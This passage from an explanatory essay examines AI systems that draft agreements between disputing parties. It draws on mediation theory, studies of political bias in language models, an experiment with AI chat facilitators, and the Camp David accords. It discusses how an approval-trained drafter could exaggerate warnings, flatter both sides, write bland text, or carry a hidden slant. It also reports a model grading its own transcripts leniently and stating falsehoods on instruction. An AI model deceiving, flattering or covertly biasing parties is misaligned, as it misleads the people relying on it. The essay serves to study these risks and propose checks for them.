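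They tested the idea on disputes over land, sea and rivers in the Americas between 1816 and 2001, treating every country in the region and every major power as a possible mediator. In a draft of the paper, they reported that democracies mediated more often, and that the global spread of democracy made less difference to whether a country mediated when its alliances closely resembled those of one of the parties. Both results would be expected if transparency and bias are alternative ways of becoming credible. But when they analysed the decision to mediate and its success together, nearly all of their measures helped to explain who mediated, and few explained who succeeded.

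A mediator's lie is also harder to expose than the Iraqi example suggests. If A gives in to a false warning that B will sue, B never has to decide whether to sue, so nobody finds out that B wouldn't have. The lying would become apparent only over many cases. In 100 disputes, an honest mediator would warn of a lawsuit about 38 times and a dishonest one 100 times. Few human mediators handle enough similar disputes, publicly enough, for anyone to notice the difference.

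### AI drafters rewarded for agreement

Nobody seems to have tested Kydd's argument on an AI system that drafts agreements, so any lesson for these systems is an inference. The model fits them well in one respect, since a system trained to win approval resembles the mediator who cares only about avoiding a lawsuit, and the parties can know this. If it told the veterans that the other residents would almost certainly sue, they would have good reason to discount the warning. The system could learn to exaggerate without its developers intending any deception, because training that rewards acceptance rewards any message that leads to it, and an exaggerated warning would do so for as long as the veterans believed it.

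The same doubt applies to friendlier claims. If a system told each side that the other was nearly ready to sign, both would have to wonder whether it would have said so anyway.

Most AI drafting doesn't depend on such claims, however. The Habermas Machine conveys views, but not information about what a group's opponents will do if that group refuses. The veterans can read a draft and see whether it keeps the names on the lawn, without trusting the drafter. They need to trust the drafter only about things they can't check, such as what the other group said in private or how it is likely to vote. Kydd's argument is therefore much more relevant to an AI system that carries messages between the parties than to one that only writes text for them to judge.

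An AI system's instructions could also be public. The town could tell the system to report its honest estimate of the chance of a lawsuit, even when this made agreement less likely, and print that instruction in the local paper. A human mediator can't publish her motives in this way. But the instruction shows only what the town asked for, and the system's training may still lead it to reassure or frighten people into a deal. The town could get more convincing evidence by running the system on 100 invented disputes with known answers and counting how often it warned of a lawsuit.

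Software might even be able to let talks fail deliberately, which Kydd argued a human mediator who wants peace would never do. Economists have designed mediation procedures that encourage parties to tell the truth, but these sometimes require the mediator to let talks fail after learning enough to save them. Otherwise a party could exaggerate its determination at no risk. A program could follow such a rule, provided its developers had not also trained it to get agreement no matter what. It is unclear whether residents would accept a mediator that occasionally let a lawsuit happen on purpose.

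The case for biased mediators applies less well to language models. The Soviet Union was useful to Pakistan because it had influence over India, but a language model has no aid to offer and no allies to bring into the talks. The parties also have to know which side a mediator favors. Pakistan knew the Soviets were India's friends, whereas a language model may have a political slant that neither the veterans nor their opponents know about. A hidden slant can distort the draft without making anyone more willing to believe the model's warnings.

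To get the benefit of a friendly warning, the town could give each side its own AI adviser and have a separate drafter write the agreement. Kydd concedes that his mediator is much like an adviser, since she only tells A what B will probably do. The veterans might listen to their own adviser if it warned that they would probably be sued and lose, but a sycophantic adviser would probably tell them they would win.

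## Can an AI drafter be even-handed, and who could check?

A union that suspects its mediator of siding with the employer can ask around about her and request a replacement. Bias in an AI drafter is harder to detect. It could come from the model's training text, the wording of the question, or instructions that neither side has seen, and even the system's developers may not know about it.

### Where slant can enter

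People in the town care most about the sentence about the cross, and what happens at each stage could change its final wording.

A language model picks up whatever phrases are common in its training data, and Sharoff warns that it tends to amplify them. A model trained mostly on court rulings might write "The town should move the religious symbol off public land." One trained mostly on veterans' newsletters might write "The town should move the war memorial off the courthouse lawn." Both describe the same move, but the first makes it sound overdue and the second disrespectful. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research by Ceron and colleagues, who sorted the political text in English training data and found that most of it leaned left.

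The question also shapes the draft. If the council asks "Should we remove the cross?", the group's statement might be "The cross should stay until the council finds a dignified place for it." If it asks "How should the courthouse honour the war dead?", the statement might be "The courthouse should display the names of all the war dead", which doesn't mention the cross. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this slant, because it comes from the council's question.

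The system can choose only among the candidate texts it has written. If all sixteen are versions of "The cross should move to the churchyard", one of them will win, even if most residents would have preferred "The cross should stay, with other symbols beside it." Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates. Its developers only made sure it didn't propose exactly the same text twice.

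Predictions can be less accurate for some people than for others. A veteran might write, "My brother's name is on that thing. Leave it be." The model could predict that he would be happy with "The names should stay on the lawn", when he would accept only "The cross should stay on the lawn." Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election could get an articulate opponent's vote right and the veteran's wrong. Models also exaggerate political differences. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that models asked to predict how Republicans and Democrats had answered an American election survey mostly placed the two parties further apart than their real answers were. A drafter making this mistake might discard a compromise that both sides would have accepted.

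The rule for choosing a text matters too. If three of five residents want the cross to stay, a majority rule might select "The cross should stay where it is." A rule that protects the least satisfied person might select "The cross should move to the churchyard, and the names should stay on the lawn." Residents can at least read the rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a model's billions of adjustable numbers.

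Finally, the organisation that sets up the system (the operator) gives the model standing instructions. If a council told it to limit legal costs, the model might write "The cross should move, to spare taxpayers a lawsuit," whereas an instruction to respect local tradition might lead it to write "The cross should stay, as part of the town's history."

### An experiment with real donations

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI facilitators help groups reach agreement, and also found signs that the facilitators changed what the groups decided. Participants divided real money among nine charities in live text chats. The AI facilitator guided the discussion and didn't write a final text, but one version mainly summarised what people had said, which is also a large part of a drafter's job.

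Participants completed three rounds in groups of three, with three different charities in each round. Each person first worked alone to divide a budget among the charities. The group then talked for five minutes, and each person divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final divisions, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. Participants knew this, so they had a reason to reach agreement.

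One study compared three models as facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini). Each of its 68 groups, 204 people in all, had a different model in each round, and every model had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The other study compared strategies, with 675 people in 225 groups. Each group had three rounds in random order: one with no facilitator, one in which Gemini summarised the discussion, and one in which Gemini stepped in when it detected any of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons.

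| Strategy comparison | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in agreement during the round (100-point scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Variance in how many messages each member sent | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

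The differences in agreement were small enough to be due to chance, but donations to the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, fell by an amount that is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). Anyone who checked only agreement would have missed this drop. The fund received $712 from this study. If every round carried equal weight, it would have received roughly $65 more without the facilitators.

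Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce ideas, and the summarising one was also told not to suggest amounts. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. A number that one person had mentioned in passing could then seem like a serious option. This is a plausible account of why the money moved, but the researchers didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why this particular fund lost out.

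The researchers designed the study to measure agreement and describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, so one could easily have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, though a result with p < 0.001 would still be significant after correcting for this. However, if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the certainty, because people who have just agreed on a split give similar answers. The groups also had little to disagree about, since at least half of them ended a round in complete agreement without a facilitator.

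Participants preferred having a facilitator. Nearly 200 comments praised the facilitator for including everyone, although members contributed no more equally than they did without one. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but participants' ratings after each round don't show this. Participants were about equally satisfied and felt about equally heard either way.

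### How slanted are current models?

The answer depends heavily on what researchers ask the models to do. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models answered the same 46 political questions as American voters, and every model came out on the Democratic side. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a June 2026 Washington Post test of more than two dozen questions of the kind people might ask a chatbot. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly all of them with left-leaning arguments only, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Elon Musk's Grok, reputed to be a conservative alternative, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

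A Swedish test produced very different results. Before the country's 2026 election, researchers had six models do 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, which produced about 148,000 texts. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

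GPT looked one-sided in Washington and balanced in Sweden. The tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of the model, but politics could also explain part of the difference, because a view that is left-wing in the United States may be centrist in Sweden. A drafter can therefore be neutral only relative to a particular population, which for the courthouse dispute is the town. Some slants don't fit a left-right scale, such as the one described in Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026).

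The companies have run their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair had one request from each political side, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. A model passed if it gave both requests similar depth, effort and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. All these models are now at least a year old.

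Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and its grades agreed with Claude's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

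OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, with five wordings for each topic that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angrily liberal questions produced the most bias in every model. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. It attributes this low rate both to the model's robustness and to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but nearly every input to a system that drafts agreements between political opponents would be slanted.

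### What the tests miss

Most of these tests examine what a model writes for one person. A drafter has to combine what several people wrote, and a model could be fair at the first task and slanted at the second. It might earn full marks on Anthropic's test by writing equally strong cases for keeping the cross when the veterans ask and for moving it when their opponents ask. But it might still propose moving the cross to the churchyard every time someone asked for a joint text.

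Research on summaries suggests this concern is real. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes giving models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise. Centrist views made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, and most models gave too much space to right-wing views, the opposite of what the chatbot tests would suggest. But Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine models tended to pull their summaries toward the centre. The studies used different articles and scoring methods, so it is unclear which tendency a drafter would have.

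Tests designed for AI mediators don't show whether a mediator is even-handed. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations based on six Harvard teaching cases and scores AI mediators on how much agreement rises, how fast they respond to trouble, and how well they handle problems such as anger or misunderstanding. None of the scores measures which side the outcome favours. Such a score would be easy to add, because each simulated negotiator has a ranked list of preferences.

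### Who controls the drafter?

A union and an employer can both refuse a mediator, and neither can give her secret instructions. A company trains an AI drafter, and the convenor, the body that organises the process, usually chooses it and writes its instructions. In the town, the convenor would be the council, which owns the lawn and is facing a lawsuit, so it would be giving private instructions to a mediator in its own dispute.

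Anthropic's promises of even-handedness don't necessarily bind the convenor. The company says organisations building on Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment found that, when Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the likely harm as low, it was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state something it had identified as false. A council that wanted the cross gone could tell such a model to say that the town would certainly lose in court.

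AI companies also face political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its political neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". Schaul mentions an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which made Democrats worry that the models would start tilting to the right. A company might respond to such pressure by retraining its model while a town was halfway through unrelated negotiations.

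Human mediators have outside interests too, and one who wants more work from an employer's law firm has a reason to please it. But the two sides can usually find out who the mediator is and who she has worked for. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run an AI mediator. For the town, a reasonable minimum would be for both sides to approve the model and its instructions, and for nobody to change either without telling them.

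### Could the town check it?

Publishing the instructions is the easiest safeguard. It would expose a council that had told the system to limit legal costs, and it can reveal subtler problems. Parisi and colleagues published theirs, and one of the sample replies they gave the summarising facilitator was "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". That is an odd example for a neutral facilitator when some of the charities protect rainforests and oceans. Instructions also affect how people see a model. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users saw popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt could make many of them more neutral and more trusted. But checking the instructions isn't enough, because the facilitators in the charity experiment were told to be neutral and still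 changed where the money went.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions of their views. The veteran could see the prediction that he would like the draft that kept only the names, and correct it. The system could also ask him a question when a prediction was uncertain. This would directly address the problem of predictions being less accurate for some people, but the researchers present it as an idea to explore and haven't tested it. Many people may not bother to make corrections, since few *Habermolt* users ever revised an opinion their agent wrote. Others could cheat, for example by claiming to hate every draft except their favourite.

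A more demanding check is to run the system again with the sides swapped. The simplest version changes only the order of the opinions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models gave less coverage to people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and that summarising in stages largely fixed this but didn't fix differences between languages or parties. To detect a preference for one side, an auditor would also have to swap the number of people on each side. Suppose the system writes 100 drafts for a group with three supporters of the cross and two opponents, and 55 of the drafts keep the cross in place. The auditor then gives it three opponents and two supporters, and 90 of the 100 new drafts move the cross. A majority of opponents gets its way far more often than a majority of supporters, which is a good reason to suspect a slant.

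An uneven result is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it, because the two sides' situations may differ. If courts usually order towns to remove such crosses, a fair drafter might reasonably propose moving the cross more often. Anthropic's paired requests apply the same idea to single answers, but nobody seems to have published such a test of a system that drafts group statements. The test would be cheap, and the town could have an auditor acceptable to both sides run it before residents saw any draft.

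The town could also ask several companies' models for rival drafts. If one draft proposed the churchyard and another proposed leaving the cross with a plaque beside it, residents would see that there was a choice. But agreement between the models would be weak evidence of fairness, because they are trained on similar text, and in the American survey test they all leaned the same way. Researchers have often compared the slants of different models, but they appear not to have tested whether people reach fairer agreements when they can choose between rival drafts. In a simple vote, the larger side could pick the draft that favoured it, so each side would need to be able to reject the winner.

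That leaves the right to dismiss the drafter, which is normal in human mediation. That right needs a fallback that doesn't favour either side, such as a human mediator both have already approved. If the council could impose its own plan once the drafter was dismissed, the side the plan hurt would be afraid to object. In the closest test so far, the web address experiment, buyers and sellers could reject one text but not the system that wrote it.

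People will also dismiss a drafter only if they notice something wrong. In the charity experiment, most participants wanted the facilitator to stay, and the Global Fund for Women couldn't object because it wasn't in the chat.

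## When is an agreement not a real one?

Even if the town finds a fair drafter and both sides accept its text, they may not have agreed on anything. In a manufactured agreement, people accept a text because of its wording or the pressure they are under, without believing what it says or intending to do it. This can happen in four ways, and the town would need a different test for each.

### Testing an acceptance

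The two sides may read the same words differently. If the text promises the cross "a dignified place near the courthouse", the veterans may picture the lawn while their opponents picture the churchyard. Before anyone signs, the mediator can ask each side privately whether particular actions, such as leaving the cross where it is, would break the agreement. If the answers differ, the two sides have not yet agreed on what the text requires.

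A text can also be too general to rule anything out. Everyone might endorse "The council should weigh every resident's view before it decides about the cross" because it allows any decision. To check for this, the mediator can ask each side to name something it wanted that the text forbids. If neither side can, they haven't settled any of their disagreement.

It takes more than one question to tell these problems apart. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents judge whether three drafts would let the cross stay on the lawn. The last column uses Dong and colleagues' measure of ambiguity, which runs from 0 when all readers agree to 1 when they split evenly:

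| Draft | Supporters who say yes | Opponents who say yes | Ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A dignified place near the courthouse" | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| "Weigh every resident's view" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "The cross moves to the churchyard by May 1" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The empty draft scores as well as the precise one because everyone agrees about what it permits. The difference between the drafts appears only when readers also say whether each one would allow the cross to be moved.

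People may also accept a text because they are exhausted or afraid of what will happen if they refuse. The mediator can give them a night to think it over, then ask again in private, when refusing is easier. A ratification vote gives union members some of this protection, though members who have gone a month without pay are still under pressure. But a delay can also bring new pressure from supporters who hate the deal, so someone who backs out a week later may have accepted freely.

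The process may change people's views, which is fine if a good argument persuaded them, but they may only have got used to the wording. To test the draft's influence, the town could randomly give half of its discussion groups a first draft that keeps the cross and the other half a first draft that moves it. If 70% of people in one half end up wanting to keep the cross and 40% in the other, the choice of draft probably explains most of the gap. The town should also ask people again a month later, which the Habermas Machine's developers didn't do.

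### Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, whose principles for peace included the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés". *Des* combines "from" and "the", so a French reader would normally understand "from the territories", meaning all of them.

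Israel argued from the English wording that the Council had left out "the" before "territories" on purpose, so that Israel could keep some of the land. Arab governments pointed to the French version and to the preamble's phrase about the inadmissibility of acquiring territory by war, a phrase Begin later refused to sign at Camp David. Even in English, the missing article isn't decisive, since a sign that says "Remove shoes before entering" means both shoes. But the omission was deliberate. Soviet diplomats had pressed for wording that covered all the territories, and Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the resolution, refused to change his text.

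Before the vote, India's delegate said his government understood the resolution to require total withdrawal. Caradon answered that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. The Council's members therefore knew they read the sentence differently, and nobody had tricked anyone. They had agreed to work from the same words, which is much less than agreeing where the border should run.

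### How long was the settlement freeze?

The dispute between Carter and Begin over Israeli settlements was more bitter, because they disagreed about whether Begin had accepted the words at all.

On the night of 16 September 1978, at Camp David, Carter and Vance met Begin, Dayan and Barak and discussed the American proposal to stop new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. *Note Prepared by President Carter* records that Begin suggested a three-month limit, a ban on civilian settlements only, or permission for a few new ones, and that Carter rejected all three. By his account, they then settled on exact wording, which Begin would put in a public letter. Under this wording, Israel would establish no new settlements "after the signing of this framework and during the negotiations", and the negotiating parties would decide about later ones.

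Barak's notes, reproduced from the Israeli archives in *Memorandum of Conversation* (Stein and Zack, 2018), give a different account. Vance asked, "What do you mean by negotiations?" Barak replied that the talks on a treaty with Egypt had a three-month limit, while the talks on the West Bank had none. Begin kept to three months, but Carter insisted that "negotiations" referred to the West Bank and Gaza. When Carter read out his proposed sentence and asked for it in writing, Begin said, "I'll think about it, and tell you tomorrow."

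The next morning Carter told Sadat that he had an agreement. That afternoon Barak brought Carter the letter from Begin, which promised a freeze only "during the agreed period for negotiations for the conclusion of the peace treaty". Carter told Barak this was unsatisfactory. The three leaders signed the frameworks that night anyway, with no agreed letter on the freeze.

People have since attributed three different lengths to it:

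| Freeze lasts until | Who held this view | When it would have ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months have passed | Begin | December 1978 |
| Talks on Palestinian self-government finish | Carter, in September 1978 | No date, since those talks never reached an agreement |
| A five-year period of self-government ends | Carter, in later statements | No date, since the period never began |

Carter's own position changed. Later that September, he wrote to Begin, "I did not interpret your agreement to imply a five-year moratorium", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*. But JTA's *U.S. Views Settlements Decision as Very Serious Matter* reported that he maintained Israel had agreed to five years.

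On 27 September Begin told Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, that he had never accepted Carter's text. He said that when he agreed to something at Camp David, he always used a few plain words such as "agreed" or "all right". He objected that the American wording would freeze settlements indefinitely and give Arabs a veto over them. Lewis asked whether he would at least discuss the question after three months, and Begin said no. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* also reports that Begin had just come from a Knesset debate in which old friends accused him of betrayal. Lewis thought the debate had destroyed any chance of changing his mind. Begin's refusal that day is therefore weak evidence about what he had been willing to accept eleven days earlier.

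Stein (2013) overstates the evidence that Begin never made the promise Carter claimed by calling it irrefutable. Barak's notes break off just after Begin's answer, when the conversation moved to another clause, so Begin could have agreed later in the evening. Barak sent Begin the notes on 20 September, after the dispute had begun, and Carter signed his own account the same day. But Begin's letter from the afternoon after the meeting fits Barak's version much better than Carter's. If Barak was right, Carter mistook a promise to reply for agreement.

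A mediator could have asked Begin, "If you finish the treaty in December, may you build in January?" Vance came close to asking this, and the answers showed that the two sides disagreed, but Carter went ahead as though no disagreement had come up.

The negotiators handled another difference better. Begin understood "Palestinians" in the text to mean "Palestinian Arabs", and "West Bank" to mean "Judea and Samaria", the biblical names. According to the State Department, Carter acknowledged this in a letter accompanying the agreements. The White House published the letter, so readers could see that Israel was using the words in its own way.

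### Does vagueness buy time?

Diplomats defend vague wording because it lets a process start before the parties are ready to settle everything. Each leader gets a text they can defend at home, and carrying out the easy parts may create enough trust to attempt the hard ones. At their 25th-anniversary reunion, the Camp David negotiators agreed that they had used "constructive ambiguity", such as the word "modalities" for arrangements they couldn't yet describe. Clear wording on settlements might well have ended the summit, since Begin said he couldn't return home with a freeze and Carter said he couldn't continue if Israel went on building. This defence resembles Sunstein's case for agreeing without shared reasons, but Sunstein's judges agree on what to do next, which the parties to a vague text may not.

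The results in Sinai support the defence. Resolution 242 didn't prevent the 1973 war, and the UN envoy Gunnar Jarring spent years trying and failing to turn it into an agreement. But it gave Carter a text that both Egypt and Israel had already accepted. According to the Israel State Archives, the old disagreements came back after the summit and the talks broke down more than once. The two countries still signed a treaty in March 1979. Israel returned all of Sinai, and the peace has lasted.

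The vague wording on the West Bank delayed the dispute, and the delay mostly benefited one side. The letters meant to clarify the freeze "never materialized", in JTA's words. Israel resumed building after its talks with Egypt ended, according to the Center for Israel Education, and the Carter administration accused Begin of breaking a promise. Stein thinks the quarrel greatly damaged American credibility with Arab leaders. Begin had told Carter that at most 3,000 people lived in the West Bank and Gaza settlements. About half a million Israelis now live in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem. Nobody can say how much of this a clearer text would have prevented, since insisting on one might have meant no agreement at all.

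Before accepting a vague clause, a party should ask who gains while the question stays open. If the town's agreement said that the council would "revisit the location of the cross in due course", the veterans could happily wait for decades, because the cross would stay on the lawn in the meantime. Setting a date and naming a person to decide would make the delay much fairer.

### Why approval favours bland text

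Diplomats choose vague words knowingly, but an AI drafter could end up using them just by learning what people approve of, because every specific promise gives somebody a reason to object. In a larger group, more people are likely to object.

Suppose each person has a 95% chance of accepting a certain sentence, independently of everyone else. A group of five will accept it unanimously 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>), but for a group of 1,000 the chance is about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. For 1,000 people to have the same 77% chance of unanimity, each would need a 99.97% chance of accepting the sentence. "Our town values its history" might be that widely acceptable, but no sentence about where to put the cross would be.

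The Habermas Machine doesn't require unanimity, and a majority may well prefer a specific draft to a vague one. A bland agreement is a greater risk under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, though a town might otherwise choose that rule because it seems fairer.

Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but warn that this may not hold for much larger and more diverse ones. They see this partly as a problem of oversight, because nobody can easily read 1,000 opinions to check whether a statement reflects them or includes some the model invented. They suggest, among other things, training a second model to criticise the text, and cite research in which such criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. In the town, a critic model could list every proposal that a draft fails to rule out.

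Recent measurements are mixed. Dong and colleagues found that the machine's statements received fewer strong endorsements when they were vague. Their result is the most relevant to the machine because people rated the statements, but the groups were small. *Habermolt* found that representative statements were hard to act on, and the simulated groups in the logic-puzzle study overstated their consensus. These two studies suggest that false agreement becomes more likely as software takes over the discussing and judging as well as the writing.

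### Flattery

A drafter can also raise approval by praising both sides without changing any terms. "We honour the veterans' sacrifice and share their neighbours' deep commitment to fairness" would please both groups and require nothing of either. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland warn in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) that users may prefer "validation to challenge" and agreement to productive disagreement. They want developers to judge these systems by whether people have an informed and representative discussion, rather than by usage. Their position paper does not measure how often this problem occurs.

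The town could measure the effect of the compliments by randomly giving some residents the full draft and others a version with the same duties but no compliments. If a smaller share of residents approved the second version, some of the approval for the full draft came from the compliments.

Some praise is meaningful, however. In the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, a symbolic concession reduced anger while money increased it, but the concession came from the enemy and required a sacrifice from them. A sentence honouring the veterans means more if their opponents would say it to them in person. The mediator can ask the opponents whether they would, and delete the sentence if they wouldn't.

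Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, suspects a similar problem with whole statements. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he asks whether the Habermas Machine merely finds a "linguistic compromise" and creates an "illusion of consensus". Its developers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect their opponents more. Sætra also worries that people who see an AI system as neutral will read its text less critically, which would make them less likely to notice blandness or flattery.

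### Would Habermas have approved?

The developers named their machine after Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions. Several critics think this misreads him. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discussion, not its goal. People have to be open to agreement, or they are only trying to impose their will, but a good discussion can end without agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article.

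On one view, an agreement has authority because of how people reached it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes deliberative democracy as a tradition that derives legitimacy from the quality of people's reasoning, not merely from adding up their preferences. But participants in the Habermas Machine never answer one another. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this "deliberation without citizens". They argue that participants change their minds because of a calculation about what people will find acceptable, not because of an argument with other people.

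Palomo Hernández adds that the process can't end by finding that the two sides are irreconcilable, because that would mean the machine had failed. He also objects that it takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces.

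Some of this criticism goes too far. Participants give reasons in their opinions and critiques, and the group statement can pass those reasons on, so they do have some indirect exchange. Palomo Hernández criticizes the machine's idea of fairness as utilitarian, but he relies on the 2022 system, which could average people's scores. The later version uses rankings. He also objects that software and its developers chose the topics, though he concedes that a group could bring its own.

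The critics have a stronger case about what changed people's minds. In the developers' own experiment, people who worked with group statements moved closer together, but people who only read one another's opinions did not. The statements may have explained the opponents' reasons better than the opponents had. They may also have made the majority's view look like the view of the whole group. The town could ask residents who changed their minds which reason persuaded them. Someone who answers "My neighbour told me she avoids the courthouse because of the cross" has responded to another person's reason, unlike someone who answers "It sounded balanced".

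### Agreeing about the disagreement

Tessler and colleagues reply that an AI mediator doesn't have to produce a single shared view. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A group can therefore endorse a text of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and use it as the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They add that the system's texts are proposals for people to criticise, change or reject.

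The political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek call a shared understanding of an unresolved dispute "meta-consensus". *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) summarises the three forms they distinguish. People can recognise one another's values as legitimate, agree on which beliefs are credible and relevant, or agree on which options are open. In the town, opponents of the cross might accept that honouring the dead is a legitimate aim. Both sides might accept that the council would probably lose a lawsuit, and that the choice is now between the churchyard and a new memorial. The two sides could agree on all of this and still vote differently.

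This is a good answer to the claim that such a system has to force people into one view, but it mainly describes what the system could do. Tessler and colleagues describe the statements in the experiments as expressing shared values in the form "We believe". Rewarding a model for approval also doesn't ensure that it will keep an awkward disagreement in the text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes requiring every draft to include a line that names the unresolved conflict, and subtracting points from any draft that leaves out an important criticism. This is a design for others to test, so it isn't yet clear whether people would still endorse the results.

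The reply also limits what a council can do with an endorsement. If residents accepted "We believe the cross should move" only as a starting point for discussion, a council that announced the statement as the town's opinion would be manufacturing an agreement, even though every resident had answered honestly. A record of disagreement carries less of this risk, and the town can check it before publication. Members of each side would read the paragraph about their own view and say whether they would sign it, then read the paragraph about the other side and predict which proposals that side would refuse.

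## Who is left out of the text?

A text can describe both sides of a dispute fairly and still fail people who have to live with the result. The convenor may never have invited them, the drafter may have heard them but left out their view, or the people who decide may ignore their view even though the text includes it. Being included at one stage doesn't help them if their view is dropped or ignored at a later one.

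### A framework for people who weren't there

The Camp David framework for the West Bank and Gaza dealt with the future of the Palestinians, who had no representative at the summit. Begin and Sadat signed it, with Carter as a witness. In the United Nations copy of the text, they recognised that a lasting peace "must involve all those who have been most deeply affected by the conflict".

The framework gave Palestinians a part in later stages. Egypt, Israel and Jordan would first agree on how to set up an elected self-governing authority and what powers to give it. Palestinians could join the Egyptian and Jordanian delegations "as mutually agreed", which allowed Israel to object to any Palestinian delegate it disliked. Palestinians would have their own negotiators only after the election, when the three governments would already have decided what the new authority could do. Palestinian refugees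 in Lebanon or Syria would have no vote, because the election was only for inhabitants of the West Bank and Gaza.

Jordan wasn't at Camp David either, although the framework called for Jordanian soldiers to patrol alongside Israeli ones. Jordan and Palestinian representatives turned down invitations to the talks on self-government, so Egypt and Israel began without them in May 1979. The talks ended in June 1982 with no agreement. Strieff cites three reasons for the failure from earlier histories: the Begin government's very narrow idea of self-government, a lack of American political will, and the absence of Palestinians.

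The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) rejected the framework. According to Palquest's *Camp David Accords, 1978-1979*, the PLO objected that a five-year transition with no stated outcome would make the occupation look legitimate and give Israel time to build more settlements. Carter thought Begin's promised freeze had dealt with the settlements. A Palestinian delegate would have had good reason to insist on seeing Begin's letter before anyone signed. In November 1979 the UN General Assembly declared in *Question of Palestine* that the accords had "no validity" in so far as they purported to determine the Palestinians' future.

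Inviting the PLO might have prevented the summit. In March 1978 fighters from Fatah, a Palestinian faction, had hijacked a bus in Israel, partly to challenge the Egyptian-Israeli talks, and 36 Israelis died. Begin was very unlikely to negotiate with the PLO six months later. The historian Seth Anziska, interviewed in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *A Genealogy of a Non-Event* (2019), argues that the accords came at the Palestinians' expense. That can be true even if Egypt and Israel had no other way to make peace.

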